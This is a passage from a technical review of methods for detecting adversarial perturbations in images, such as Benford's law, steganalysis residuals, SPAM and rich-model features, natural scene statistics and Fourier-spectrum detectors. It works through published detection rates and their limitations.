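On images not used to choose these settings, the detector caught 95.0% of 21,673 perturbed images and flagged 2.13% of an equal number of clean ones. Liang and colleagues had tuned it using only FGSM, but the test attacks included two that search for very small perturbations. However, about four-fifths of the test images were digits. If each attack had equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, the published counts imply that the detector flagged about 1% of clean digits but 7% of clean photographs. It caught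 about 96% of perturbed digits and 91% of perturbed photographs.

Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, using an attack that accepted only images whose predicted class stayed the same after cleaning. It succeeded on 67.4% of 1,000 digits. Several earlier detectors did worse, failing almost completely against such attacks.

### Hidden pictures in the transparency channel

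Histogram overlap works much better when the detector can obtain two versions of the same picture. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*. Some image files have a fourth channel, alpha, which gives each pixel's opacity from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). Image viewers use it to blend the picture with the background, but many models read only the colour channels. An attacker can therefore store one picture in the colour channels and choose the alpha values so that people see a different one.

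On a white background, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the calculation for a greyscale pixel is

seen by people = alpha × stored brightness + (1 − alpha)

To make a stored brightness of 0.2 look like 0.8, the attacker sets alpha to (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The blend is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8. In one demonstration, people saw an industrial screw thread while the model received a picture of a cat. The model may classify the picture it receives correctly, so this is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense.

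The detector of Jiang and colleagues computes both pictures from the file, the one the model receives and the one a person would see on white. Its score is

(1 − histogram overlap) + mean squared difference between the two pictures

and it flags the file at 0.406 or above. One attacked image had an overlap of 1.1% and a mean squared difference of 0.125, for a score of about 1.11. Overlap was also very low in other industrial images, at 7.2% for welds and zero for cracks in steel. One reason is that alpha cannot exceed 1, so the stored picture can never be brighter than the visible one at any pixel. The attacker has to darken it, which moves its histogram to the left.

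On 1,000 clean and 1,000 manipulated images, the detector's AUROC was 99.8%. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 3.2% of clean images and missed 4.6% of manipulated ones. The paper elsewhere claims 100% detection with no false alarms, which cannot be true of this larger test. A fully opaque image always scores 0 because its two versions are identical, so only clean images that use transparency can cause false alarms.

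This problem is far easier than detecting FGSM or PGD because the file contains everything needed for the comparison and the two pictures differ greatly. By contrast, for the ±8 perturbation of the smooth photograph above, even a detector that had the clean original would find an overlap of 99.4%, which is too close to 100% to be of much use.

### Histograms after filtering

Small perturbations are hard to detect from raw pixel values, so a detector may do better by filtering the image first and taking a histogram of the result. Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a "histogram method" that uses the small learned filters that the network's first convolutional layer applies across the image. The method makes a histogram of each filter's absolute outputs. Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos observed fewer large outputs for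 a perturbed digit than for its original. Their detector gives all the histograms to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups.

The detector was trained on 1,000 clean digits and 1,000 digits perturbed by an iterative attack, then tested on 2,000 of each. It caught 96.5% of the perturbed digits with a precision (the share of flagged images that were perturbed) of 97.9%, which implies a false positive rate of about 2%. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the images lowered the true positive rate to 74.9% and the precision to 79.7%, which implies a false positive rate of about 19%.

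To make the method less sensitive to noise, Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos changed each image slightly in the direction that made the network more confident in its existing answer, and added the histograms of the changed image. With the same noise, the true positive rate rose to 87.2% and the precision to 85.5%, but results without noise were slightly worse. Both versions of the method need access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered only MNIST, where even a histogram of raw pixel values changes a great deal.

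### Benford's law

Another approach keeps only the leading digit of each number, which is 1 for 176 and 5 for 54. Benford's law predicts that in many natural collections of numbers, the share with leading digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The law tends to hold when numbers spread smoothly over several powers of ten, as the lengths of rivers do. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 10 to 20 takes up the same share of the distance from 10 to 100.

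Accountants use Benford's law to look for fraud, and image analysts use it to look for editing. *On the use of Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images* (2020) lists earlier uses, such as checking whether an image was compressed once or twice. Pixel values fit the law poorly because they stop at 255. *Benford's Law for Natural and Synthetic Images* (2005) found that light intensities in natural images follow it closely, but only under certain constraints.

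Zago, Antonelo and colleagues (2021), in *Benford’s law*, applied it to adversarial perturbations by looking at changes in brightness instead. Their method has four steps:

1. At each pixel, apply two Sobel filters. One subtracts the column of pixels on the left from the column on the right, counting the middle row twice. The other does the same for the rows above and below.
2. Square the two results, add them and take the square root. This gives the image's gradient magnitude, which is large at edges and small in flat areas.
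3. Find the leading digit of every magnitude and calculate the share of each digit.
4. Compute the KS distance between these nine shares and Benford's law.

For the 3 × 3 patch with rows (10, 10, 12), (10, 11, 13) and (10, 12, 14), the Sobel filters give a horizontal gradient of 12 and a vertical gradient of 6. The gradient magnitude is √(12² + 6²), or about 13.4, so its leading digit is 1.

A photograph can fit the law because its gradient magnitudes range from very small values in smooth areas to several hundred at sharp edges. One plausible reason a perturbation disturbs the fit is that it adds gradients of roughly the same size everywhere, which replace the small values. The table shows the calculated effect of independent bell-shaped noise alone in an otherwise flat area, for pixel values from 0 to 255.

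| Leading digit | Benford's law | Noise of 4 grey levels | Noise of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 42.6% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 9.8% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 to 9 together | 30.1% | 17.0% | 24.2% |
| KS distance | 0 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Stronger noise gives a smaller distance from Benford's law here, because the result depends on where the typical gradient falls between one power of ten and the next. The distance therefore need not rise steadily with ε. Camera noise would have the same effect as an attacker's noise, so a clean photograph of a plain wall could also deviate from the law.

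Zago and colleagues took 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacked them, and measured how well one cut-off could separate clean images from perturbed ones. They tested PGD with an L∞ limit and with an L2 limit, as well as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which searches for a very small perturbation. These were the highest shares of images that any cut-off placed on the correct side:

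| Attack | KS | KL |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| PGD, L2 limit | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 83.3% | 65.1% |

With equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, guessing would give 50%. The 81.8% for L2 attacks means that nearly one image in five is misclassified, which is a lot for a filter that mostly receives clean images. KS did better than KL against every attack. This may be because noise moves neighbouring digits in the same direction, as in the table above, and these changes accumulate in the running total that KS uses.

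The cut-offs came from the same images that Zago and colleagues used to measure the separation, so the percentages are somewhat optimistic. Fitting a single number to so many images probably adds little error. The choice of images matters more, because the law may fit photographs from another source less well, and a cut-off chosen on one collection could then flag too many of those photographs.

Zago and colleagues also found that the average distance from Benford's law grew with the size of the attack. The FGSM budgets they show are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of the pixel range, or about 26, 51 and 128 grey levels. Changes of this size are easy to see in a photograph, so the trend is weak evidence about attacks of 2 to 8 grey levels.

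Zago and colleagues also followed eleven ImageNet images through each step of an L2 attack. Many images crossed the cut-off before the classifier got them wrong, so the researchers suggest that a detector could notice an attack in progress. That would help against an attacker who sends each attempt to the defended system. But PGD needs the model's gradient, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can run every step privately and submit only the final image.

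Ordinary image faults can also change the leading digits. O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024), in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, tested 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs and copies with blur, fog, low contrast or Gaussian noise. They applied a discrete cosine transform, which describes each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, and used a symmetric variant of KL divergence to measure how far the leading digits of the coefficients were from Benford's law. Blur, fog and low contrast raised the median distance, but mild and moderate Gaussian noise did not.

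Both findings are a problem for detecting attacks, because a detector built this way could flag a foggy photograph and miss a noisy one, even though noise is more like an adversarial perturbation than fog is. The result may not fully apply to Zago and colleagues' method, which uses gradient magnitudes. More recent work supports using gradients rather than raw pixel values. In the 51-feature detector of Yang and colleagues, measures of frequency and gradient influenced the decisions most. A histogram of the differences between neighbouring pixels uses the same kind of information without reducing each number to its leading digit.

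## Differences between neighbouring pixels

In most parts of a natural image, a pixel differs little from the ones around it, so a program can predict its value from its neighbours. Changing the pixel makes the prediction worse. Steganalysts rely on this to find hidden messages, because people often hide them by changing many pixel values slightly. They look at the residual, the difference between a pixel's actual and predicted values. Large residuals in a smooth part of an image suggest that someone has altered it.

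A person hiding a message chooses which pixels to change so that the image still looks statistically ordinary, but an attacker who expects no detector only needs a wrong classification and can ignore the pixel statistics. *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, the 2018 paper that used an early steganalysis filter against PGD, therefore predicts that the larger the changes an attacker makes to be sure of fooling the classifier, the easier they should be to detect.

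### A filter that predicts each pixel

The filter uses the eight pixels around each pixel. The side neighbours are the pixels above, below, left and right.

prediction = ½ × (sum of the four side neighbours) − ¼ × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

In a flat patch where every pixel is 100, the prediction is ½ × 400 − ¼ × 400 = 100, so the residual is 0. If an attacker raises the middle pixel to 108, its prediction stays at 100 and its residual becomes 8. The change also shifts the predictions for the surrounding pixels, giving each side neighbour a residual of −4 and each diagonal neighbour a residual of 2.

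A steady rise in brightness leaves no residual, and neither does a straight vertical or horizontal edge, as with the 2 × 2 filter for estimating noise. In a patch with three identical rows of 10, 10 and 50, the side neighbours of the middle pixel add up to 80 and the diagonal ones to 120. The prediction is 80/2 − 120/4 = 10, which is correct. Corners, slanted edges and texture leave residuals.

Suppose an attacker moves every pixel up or down by ε, choosing each direction independently. Each residual then changes by the pixel's own change, minus half of each side neighbour's change, plus a quarter of each diagonal neighbour's. The variance of this total is ε² times the sum of the squared weights:

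1² + 4 × (½)² + 4 × (¼)² = 2.25

The spread (standard deviation) is the square root of the variance, or 1.5ε. Changes of ±8 grey levels therefore give the residuals a spread of 12 in an area where they were zero before. But if all nine pixels change by the same amount, the prediction changes by that amount too, and the residual stays the same however large ε is.

Camera noise is also mostly independent from pixel to pixel, so the filter multiplies it by 1.5 as well. In a smooth area with natural noise of 2 grey levels, the ±8 attack raises the spread of the residuals from 3 to about 12.4. It raises the unfiltered noise by the same ratio, from 2 to about 8.2, but the filter helps by keeping more of the scene out of the measurement.

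### From residuals to a score

The filter comes from weighted stego-image (WS) steganalysis. In *Improved Weighted Stego Image Steganalysis*, Böhme (2010) describes WS as modelling an image with two functions, one that predicts each pixel and one that gives the confidence in that prediction. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, the confidence weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (5 + v), where v is the variance of the eight neighbours. A pixel in a perfectly flat area (1/5) therefore counts 20 times as much as one in a texture with a variance of 95 (1/100). The score is the average of the residuals, each multiplied by its weight.

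The printed formula keeps the sign of each residual, so positive and negative residuals can cancel. Without the weights, they would cancel almost completely. The altered pixel in the flat patch produced one residual of 8, four of −4 and four of 2, which sum to zero. The same is true of any change that is not at the border of the image.

Steganalysis can use the sign of the change to each pixel value. One simple way to hide a message is to replace the last binary digit of each pixel value, which can raise an even value by 1 or lower an odd value by 1, but never the reverse. The direction of any change is therefore predictable at each pixel. An adversarial perturbation can raise or lower any pixel value, so its direction can't be predicted this way.

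The weights make the printed formula work on black backgrounds, a case that matters for MNIST. If an attacker raises a single pixel on a black background by 26 grey levels, its residual of 26 has the full weight of 1/5, because all its neighbours are black. The neighbours' residuals have a weight of only about 1/79, because the altered pixel adds to the variance around them. The weighted sum is about 4.9. Lowering a pixel by 26 on a grey background gives about −4.9, so in a photograph with equal numbers of raised and lowered pixels, the changes would cancel and the score would stay near zero. On a black background, pixels can only be raised, so this cancellation doesn't occur at first. The score weakens once the attacker has raised about half of the pixels, because the remaining black ones then act like lowered pixels.

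Averaging absolute residuals would avoid the problem, and the program that produced the published results may do this. A detector for photographs that follows the printed formula exactly would probably work badly.

WS steganalysis also assumes that prediction errors are unrelated to the hidden changes. In *Exploring Diffusion-Inspired Pixel Predictors for WS Steganalysis*, Beneš and Böhme (2024) trained a neural network to predict pixels in a way that enforces this condition. The predictions improved most in textured regions, and the detector raised significantly fewer false alarms. The condition may be harder to meet for adversarial perturbations, because the gradient that determines them depends on the image's content.

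### Results on handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* used the 10,000 test digits of MNIST and two classifiers. One was an ordinary network. The other had undergone adversarial training, which means that it had learned from perturbed images with correct labels, in this case from PGD perturbations with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers ran PGD against both networks at 50 budgets from 0.01 to 0.50. With a threshold equal to the highest score among 50,000 clean training digits, they observed no false alarms in any test. These were the true positive rates at some of the budgets:

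| ε | In grey levels | Attack on the ordinary model | Attack on the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 89 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 102 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 128 | 100% | 99.9% |

The detector missed every attack at 13 grey levels, a larger change than attackers usually need on a photograph. This is partly because the threshold was strict. A lower one would have caught more attacks but also raised some false alarms.

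The attacks on the adversarially trained model were much harder to detect. In preliminary tests, these perturbations changed more pixels in a uniform way, which kept the pixels closer to the filter's predictions. This agrees with the calculation above, where a change shared by neighbouring pixels leaves no residual. At 51 grey levels, the detector caught every attack on the other model but fewer than 1% of those on the adversarially trained one, so the perturbation budget alone is a poor guide to whether a residual filter will detect an attack.

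The researchers also combined the two defences by giving the classifier only the images that the detector did not flag. Accuracy never fell below 96% with the adversarially trained model or below 50% with the ordinary one. These figures must count a flagged image as a success, because the ordinary model alone misclassified every digit at ε = 0.17. The combination works because the adversarially trained model resists small perturbations and the detector catches large ones.

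At intermediate budgets, most of the 96% comes from the classifier. At ε = 0.35 the detector missed 68% of the perturbed digits, so the adversarially trained model must have classified about 94% of those correctly. The paper's table gives the detector a true positive rate of 13.7% for this model at ε = 0.33, although the text claims that it separates clean and perturbed digits perfectly from ε = 0.31 upwards. All the attacks targeted only the classifier.

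### SPAM features

A single average discards most of the information in the residuals. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tests two much larger sets of statistics on photographs. It follows up a remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial perturbations are "a sort of accidental steganography".

The smaller set is called SPAM, short for subtractive pixel adjacency matrix. It records which differences between neighbouring pixels tend to follow one another:

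1. Choose a direction, such as left to right, and subtract from each pixel the next pixel in that direction.
2. Keep only differences from −3 to 3, which leaves seven possible values.
3. For every possible pair of consecutive differences, calculate how often each of the seven values comes next. This gives 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 probabilities.
4. Do the same in all eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical sets into one set and the four diagonal sets into another, for a total of 686 features.

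A row of five pixels with the value 80 has the differences 0, 0, 0, 0. If an attacker raises the middle pixel by 2, the differences become 0, −2, 2, 0. Changing one pixel shifts two consecutive differences by the same amount in opposite directions. If the changes to the pixels are independent, consecutive differences in the perturbation have a correlation of −0.5. Smooth shading has the opposite tendency, because a small rise in brightness is often followed by another. The order of the differences can therefore reveal a perturbation even if their average size is normal for a textured photograph.

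SPAM needs large images because it estimates each set of 343 probabilities from the pixels of a single image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, while a 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many. Liu and colleagues say their method does not do very well on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The Spatial Rich Model

The larger set is the Spatial Rich Model, which has 34,671 features. It predicts each pixel in 45 ways and computes a residual for each prediction, whereas SPAM uses only the difference between two adjacent pixels. Some of the residuals come from linear filters like the one above. The others are the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals. For example, if the residual is 3 horizontally and −1 vertically, the smallest is −1 and the largest is 3.

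The program then rounds the residuals to a few levels and cuts off extreme values. It counts how often each combination of levels occurs in groups of four neighbouring residuals, in a row or column, across the whole image. With five levels there are 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. Repeating this for the different predictors and for finer and coarser rounding produces the 34,671 features.

Both sets contain multiple features, so they can't be compared directly with a single threshold. Liu and colleagues used an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, each of which votes based on a random selection of the features. Such a detector has to be trained on examples of an attack, whereas the threshold for a single statistic can be set using clean images alone.

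### Results on photographs

Liu and colleagues attacked the image classifier VGG-16 using 40,000 ImageNet photographs, 10,000 of which they kept for testing. The DeepFool attack moves an image step by step towards the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. Perturbation budgets are in grey levels.

| Attack | SPAM: true positive rate | SPAM: false positive rate | Rich model: true positive rate | Rich model: false positive rate |
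|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.3% | 5.1% | 97.9% | 2.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1% | 2.9% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| Iterative, ε = 2 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 97.0% | 3.3% |
| Iterative, ε = 8 | 96.0% | 3.9% | 98.1% | 2.0% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84.8% | 14.5% | 94.9% | 5.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 67.8% | 30.4% | 90.9% | 11.9% |

The results at 2 grey levels are far better than one would expect from a plain noise estimate. One likely reason is that a classifier with hundreds of features can learn to distinguish texture from noise. JPEG compression may also help, because it removes much of the fine noise in ImageNet photographs that would otherwise hide a weak perturbation.

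The Carlini–Wagner attack was the hardest to detect. With SPAM, the detector missed almost a third of these attacks and flagged almost a third of the clean photographs. A competing detector that uses the network's hidden layers was close to chance, correctly classifying 53% of the clean images and 52% of the perturbed ones.

Each detector in the table was trained and tested on the same attack. Since a defender cannot know which attack to expect, Liu and colleagues suggest running one detector for each common attack, but the false alarms would then accumulate. If an image counted as perturbed whenever any of the four rich-model detectors flagged it, with the FGSM and iterative detectors trained at ε = 2, the false positive rate would be between 12% and 23%. It would be 12% if the other three flagged only photographs that the Carlini–Wagner detector also flagged, and 23% if no two detectors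 flagged the same photograph.

Liu and colleagues improved both feature sets by giving more weight to pixels that an attacker would be likely to change. For most of the attacks, they found those pixels by running 100 trial attacks on each image, each aimed at a different randomly chosen class. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the weighting raised SPAM's true positive rate to 83.0% and reduced its false positive rate to 19.8%. The rich model's rates became 93.4% and 7.7%. However, the trial attacks need access to the classifier and take far more computation than calculating the features, so the improved versions lose two of the main advantages of input statistics.

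### A failed reproduction

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, report that they could not reproduce the good results Liu and colleagues had obtained with the rich model. They suggest finer attacks and the rounding of pixel values to whole numbers as possible reasons.

Many attacks calculate fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Rounding them to the nearest whole number can destroy part of a weak perturbation, and the classifier may then classify the image correctly again. Bonnet and colleagues chose whole-number values that kept the image misclassified and the total change small. They also adjusted FGSM and PGD to each photograph by gradually increasing the change until the attack succeeded.

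They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier than VGG-16, using 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. They trained their detectors only on FGSM and tested them on four attacks. DDN is another attack that looks for a small L2 change. The second column gives a typical RMS change, calculated by dividing the average L2 size of the perturbation by the square root of 150,528, the number of values in a photograph. The last three columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

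| Attack | RMS change in grey levels | Rich model | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.74 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 0.22 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.25 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 0.48 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

These perturbations are extremely weak. An RMS change of 0.22 grey levels is equivalent to changing fewer than 5% of the values by one level each. The FGSM attack with ε = 2 in the earlier experiment has an RMS change of about 2, nearly three times as large as the FGSM change here. This difference in strength may explain much of the gap between the two studies, although the classifiers, the training attacks and the false positive rates also differ.

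The first column of detection rates comes from the ordinary rich model, which Bonnet and colleagues applied only to the brightness of each image. Brightness is a weighted average of red, green and blue, so independent changes to the three colours partly cancel. With the commonly used weights, independent changes of equal size shrink by about a third. The colour version of the rich model has only 18,157 features but detected 11 to 16 percentage points more of the attacks.

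Unlike the detectors of Liu and colleagues, these were tested on attacks absent from their training, and all three transferred well. They detected DDN at a higher rate than FGSM itself. The detectors seem to have learned something that gradient-based attacks have in common, at least when those attacks target the same classifier.

SRNet, a neural network designed for steganalysis, did best against every attack. Yousfi writes in his doctoral dissertation that neural networks also "clearly outcompete" rich models at detecting hidden messages. The two approaches can be combined. In 2021, Gao, Yu and colleagues made noise maps with rich-model filters and fed them to a neural network along with the original colour image.

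### Natural scene statistics

Another way to deal with the variety of clean photographs is to express each pixel relative to the contrast around it. For a pixel with brightness I, the locally normalized brightness is

(I − μ) ÷ (σ + c)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding 7 × 7 pixels, with more weight on those near the centre, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A sky pixel 3 grey levels above its local mean, where the local standard deviation is 2, has a value of about 1.5. So does a gravel pixel 30 levels above its local mean where the standard deviation is 20.

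In many natural photographs, the histogram of these values is close to a bell curve. This is an example of natural scene statistics, regularities that hold across photographs of very different subjects. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, assume that adversarial perturbations disturb these regularities. In one example, the clean photograph has a roughly bell-shaped histogram, while the histograms after FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks clearly depart from that shape.

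In a perfectly flat area, for example, random changes of ±8 hardly move the local mean and produce a local standard deviation of about 8, so the normalized values lie near −1 and 1. Their histogram has two peaks. Natural noise of 2 grey levels would blur these peaks but not merge them. If the changes were only ±1, the same noise would hide the peaks and leave a histogram very close to a bell curve. A detector that relied on this shape alone would therefore have trouble detecting perturbations with small budgets.

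Kherchouche and colleagues describe each image with 18 numbers. Two are the shape and variance of a generalized bell curve fitted to the normalized pixel values. The other 16 come from multiplying each pixel's normalized value by that of a neighbour, horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals. For each of these four directions, they fitted an asymmetric curve to the products and recorded its mean, its shape and its left and right variances. Neighbouring pixels in a clean image tend to be on the same side of the local mean, which makes the product positive. Changing pixels independently puts more neighbours on opposite sides, so negative products become more common.

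A support vector machine learned to separate clean images from perturbed ones using these 18 numbers. For each of three collections, it trained on 1,000 clean images and the same images after a PGD attack. The test used only attacks that had fooled the classifier. Tiny-ImageNet contains colour images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes.

The detector caught every FGSM and PGD image in all three collections. It also caught every Carlini–Wagner image from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 98% of those from Tiny-ImageNet. The false positive rate was 1.9% for MNIST, 2.0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.3% for Tiny-ImageNet.

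The AUROC exceeded about 99.7% for every attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues expected SPAM and the rich model to do poorly, 18 features gave almost perfect results. Using few features helps with small images because each feature draws on all the pixels, whereas SPAM divides them among hundreds of combinations.

The attacks were fairly strong, however. Kherchouche and colleagues tested the detector under the same conditions as their full defence, with a PGD budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for the colour images, or about 77 and 8 grey levels. They required the Carlini–Wagner attack to fool the classifier by a wide margin, which usually takes a larger perturbation. Liu and colleagues set the required margin to zero, so the 98% on Tiny-ImageNet and SPAM's 67.8% on ImageNet are not a fair comparison of the two sets of features.

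Another limitation is that the false positive rates of about 2% apply only to unmodified images from the same collections as the training examples. Locally normalized brightness comes from image quality assessment, where programs use it to judge how distorted a photograph is without comparing it to the original. Features based on it may therefore also change when a clean photograph is noisy, blurred or heavily compressed.

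## Frequency content and principal components

A frequency transform separates an image's fine grain from the scene by describing the image as a sum of slow and fast waves. It does this for the whole image at once, unlike a residual filter. Principal component analysis is similar but uses patterns learned from a collection of images instead of waves.

### An image as a sum of waves

The Fourier transform describes a row of N pixels as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles across the row. The wave with 0 cycles is a constant, the average brightness. The fastest wave alternates between bright and dark at every pixel. Each wave has a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives the position of its peaks. The energy at frequency k is

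E(k) = (1/N) × { [Σ x(n) cos(2πkn/N)]² + [Σ x(n) sin(2πkn/N)]² }

where x(n) is the value of pixel n, counting from 0, and the sums run over the whole row. The energies for k = 0 to N − 1 add up to the sum of the squared pixel values. Positions k and N − k always have the same energy, so the fastest wave is in the middle of the list, at k = N/2.

To compute the Fourier transform of an image, a program transforms the rows and then the columns, which gives waves in all directions. The discrete cosine transform is similar but uses only cosines, so each wave has a single positive or negative coefficient and no separate phase.

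Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, because skies, walls and faces change little from one pixel to the next. Energy falls very roughly with the square of the frequency, so a wave with 50 cycles across the picture typically has about a hundredth of the energy of one with 5. A perturbation that independently moves each pixel up or down by ε instead adds the same energy, ε² on average, to every frequency.

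Suppose each slow wave in a photograph has an energy of 100,000 and each of the fastest waves has 20. Changes of ±8 grey levels add 64 to the energy of each wave. The slow waves gain less than 0.1%, while the fastest waves rise from 20 to 84. Changes of ±2 add only 4, raising the fastest waves to 24.

A simple score is the share of energy above a cut-off, leaving out the constant:

share = energy above the cut-off ÷ energy at all frequencies except 0

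In a row of four pixels a, b, c and d, the fastest wave has an energy of (a − b + c − d)² ÷ 4, and only this wave counts as high-frequency here. The table shows the score for a slow wave with three different perturbations, each at ε = 4.

| Change | Pixels | Energy without the constant | High-frequency energy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 110, 100, 90, 100 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 114, 96, 94, 96 | 264 | 64 | 24% |
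| +4, +4, +4, −4 | 114, 104, 94, 96 | 248 | 16 | 6.5% |
| +4, +4, −4, −4 | 114, 104, 86, 96 | 424 | 0 | 0% |

The score misses the last perturbation completely, although it changes every pixel by as much as the others do.

The gradient-energy score T is closely related but needs no cut-off, because squaring the differences between neighbouring pixels weights each wave's energy by roughly the square of its frequency. Simple differences underestimate the slope of the highest-frequency waves, which Corbino gives as the reason more elaborate operators widened the gap between clean and attacked images.

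### Detectors trained on the Fourier spectrum

*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) used the magnitudes of all the waves instead of a single share. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 magnitudes in each of three colours, or 3,072 in total. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number and adds up the results, turned them into one score. The researchers trained a separate detector for each attack on clean images and successfully attacked copies. The first three attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 grey levels.

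| Attack | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Iterative | 97.8% | 94.1% |
| PGD | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 56.1% | 54.8% |

The detector transferred well among the first three attacks. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at least 97.3% when it was trained on any one of them and tested on another. It did little better than chance against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. A version that used phases instead of magnitudes failed against all five attacks.

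Harder and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the outputs of the classifier's hidden layers to detect the two difficult attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the phases of the transformed outputs gave an AUROC of 92.2% for DeepFool and 93.3% for Carlini–Wagner. However, this detector needs access to the model.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) tested the image-only method on AutoAttack, a standard benchmark that runs four attacks in turn. It replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The abstract gives a detection accuracy of 99.3% on ImageNet at 8 grey levels, but that figure is the true positive rate. The paper gives no false positive rates, so the ones below are calculated from its F1 scores, which combine precision with the true positive rate,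 assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and perturbed images.

| ε in grey levels | CIFAR-10: attack success | True positive rate | False positive rate | ImageNet: attack success | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.7% | 13% | 100% | 91.3% | 45% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 94.7% | 28% | 100% | 72.0% | 67% |
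| 1 | 49.6% | 77.3% | 41% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 55% |

On ImageNet, the detector flagged more than a quarter of the clean photographs as adversarial even at the largest perturbation budget. At a budget of 1 grey level it did no better than chance, while the attack still fooled the classifier almost every time. On CIFAR-10, the weakest perturbations were also hard to detect, but about half of them failed to fool the classifier.

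AutoAttack runs two variants of PGD first and passes on only the images on which they fail, so the results in the table probably reflect PGD more than the other two attacks. When Lorenz and colleagues tested logistic regression on each attack separately, its F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 91% to 94% for the PGD variants. It was 60% for FAB, which looks for a minimal change, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

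A second paper from the same group, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, compared image sizes. These are the results for PGD, with the false positive rates calculated in the same way:

| Images | Size in pixels | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 32 × 32 | 88.3% | 36% |
| ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 95.7% | 36% |
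| ImageNet | 128 × 128 | 97.3% | 17% |
| Celebrity faces | 32 × 32 | 69.3% | 32% |
| Celebrity faces | 64 × 64 | 95.3% | 13% |
| Celebrity faces | 128 × 128 | 100% | 4% |

Shrinking a picture brings distant parts of the scene next to each other, so neighbouring pixels differ more and the clean picture has more high-frequency energy. This may be why attacks on the smaller versions were harder to detect. Size isn't the only factor, though, because the detector caught all the PGD attacks on the equally small CIFAR-10 images with a false positive rate of about 10%. Detection of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks was close to chance at every size.

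Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack at 8 grey levels is an unrealistically strong test, because even a simple detector can detect it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, repeats this criticism and measures robustness with FGSM and PGD instead. Near-perfect detection scores at 8 grey levels are therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch the weaker attacks that also work on photographs.

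### When perturbations are not high-frequency

Harder and colleagues also trained detectors on parts of the spectrum. For the iterative attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 53.8% for positions 0 to 8, 98.0% for 8 to 16, 98.5% for 16 to 24 and 59.0% for 24 to 32. They took the positions to run from lowest to highest frequency and concluded that adversarial attacks are mainly a mid-frequency issue.

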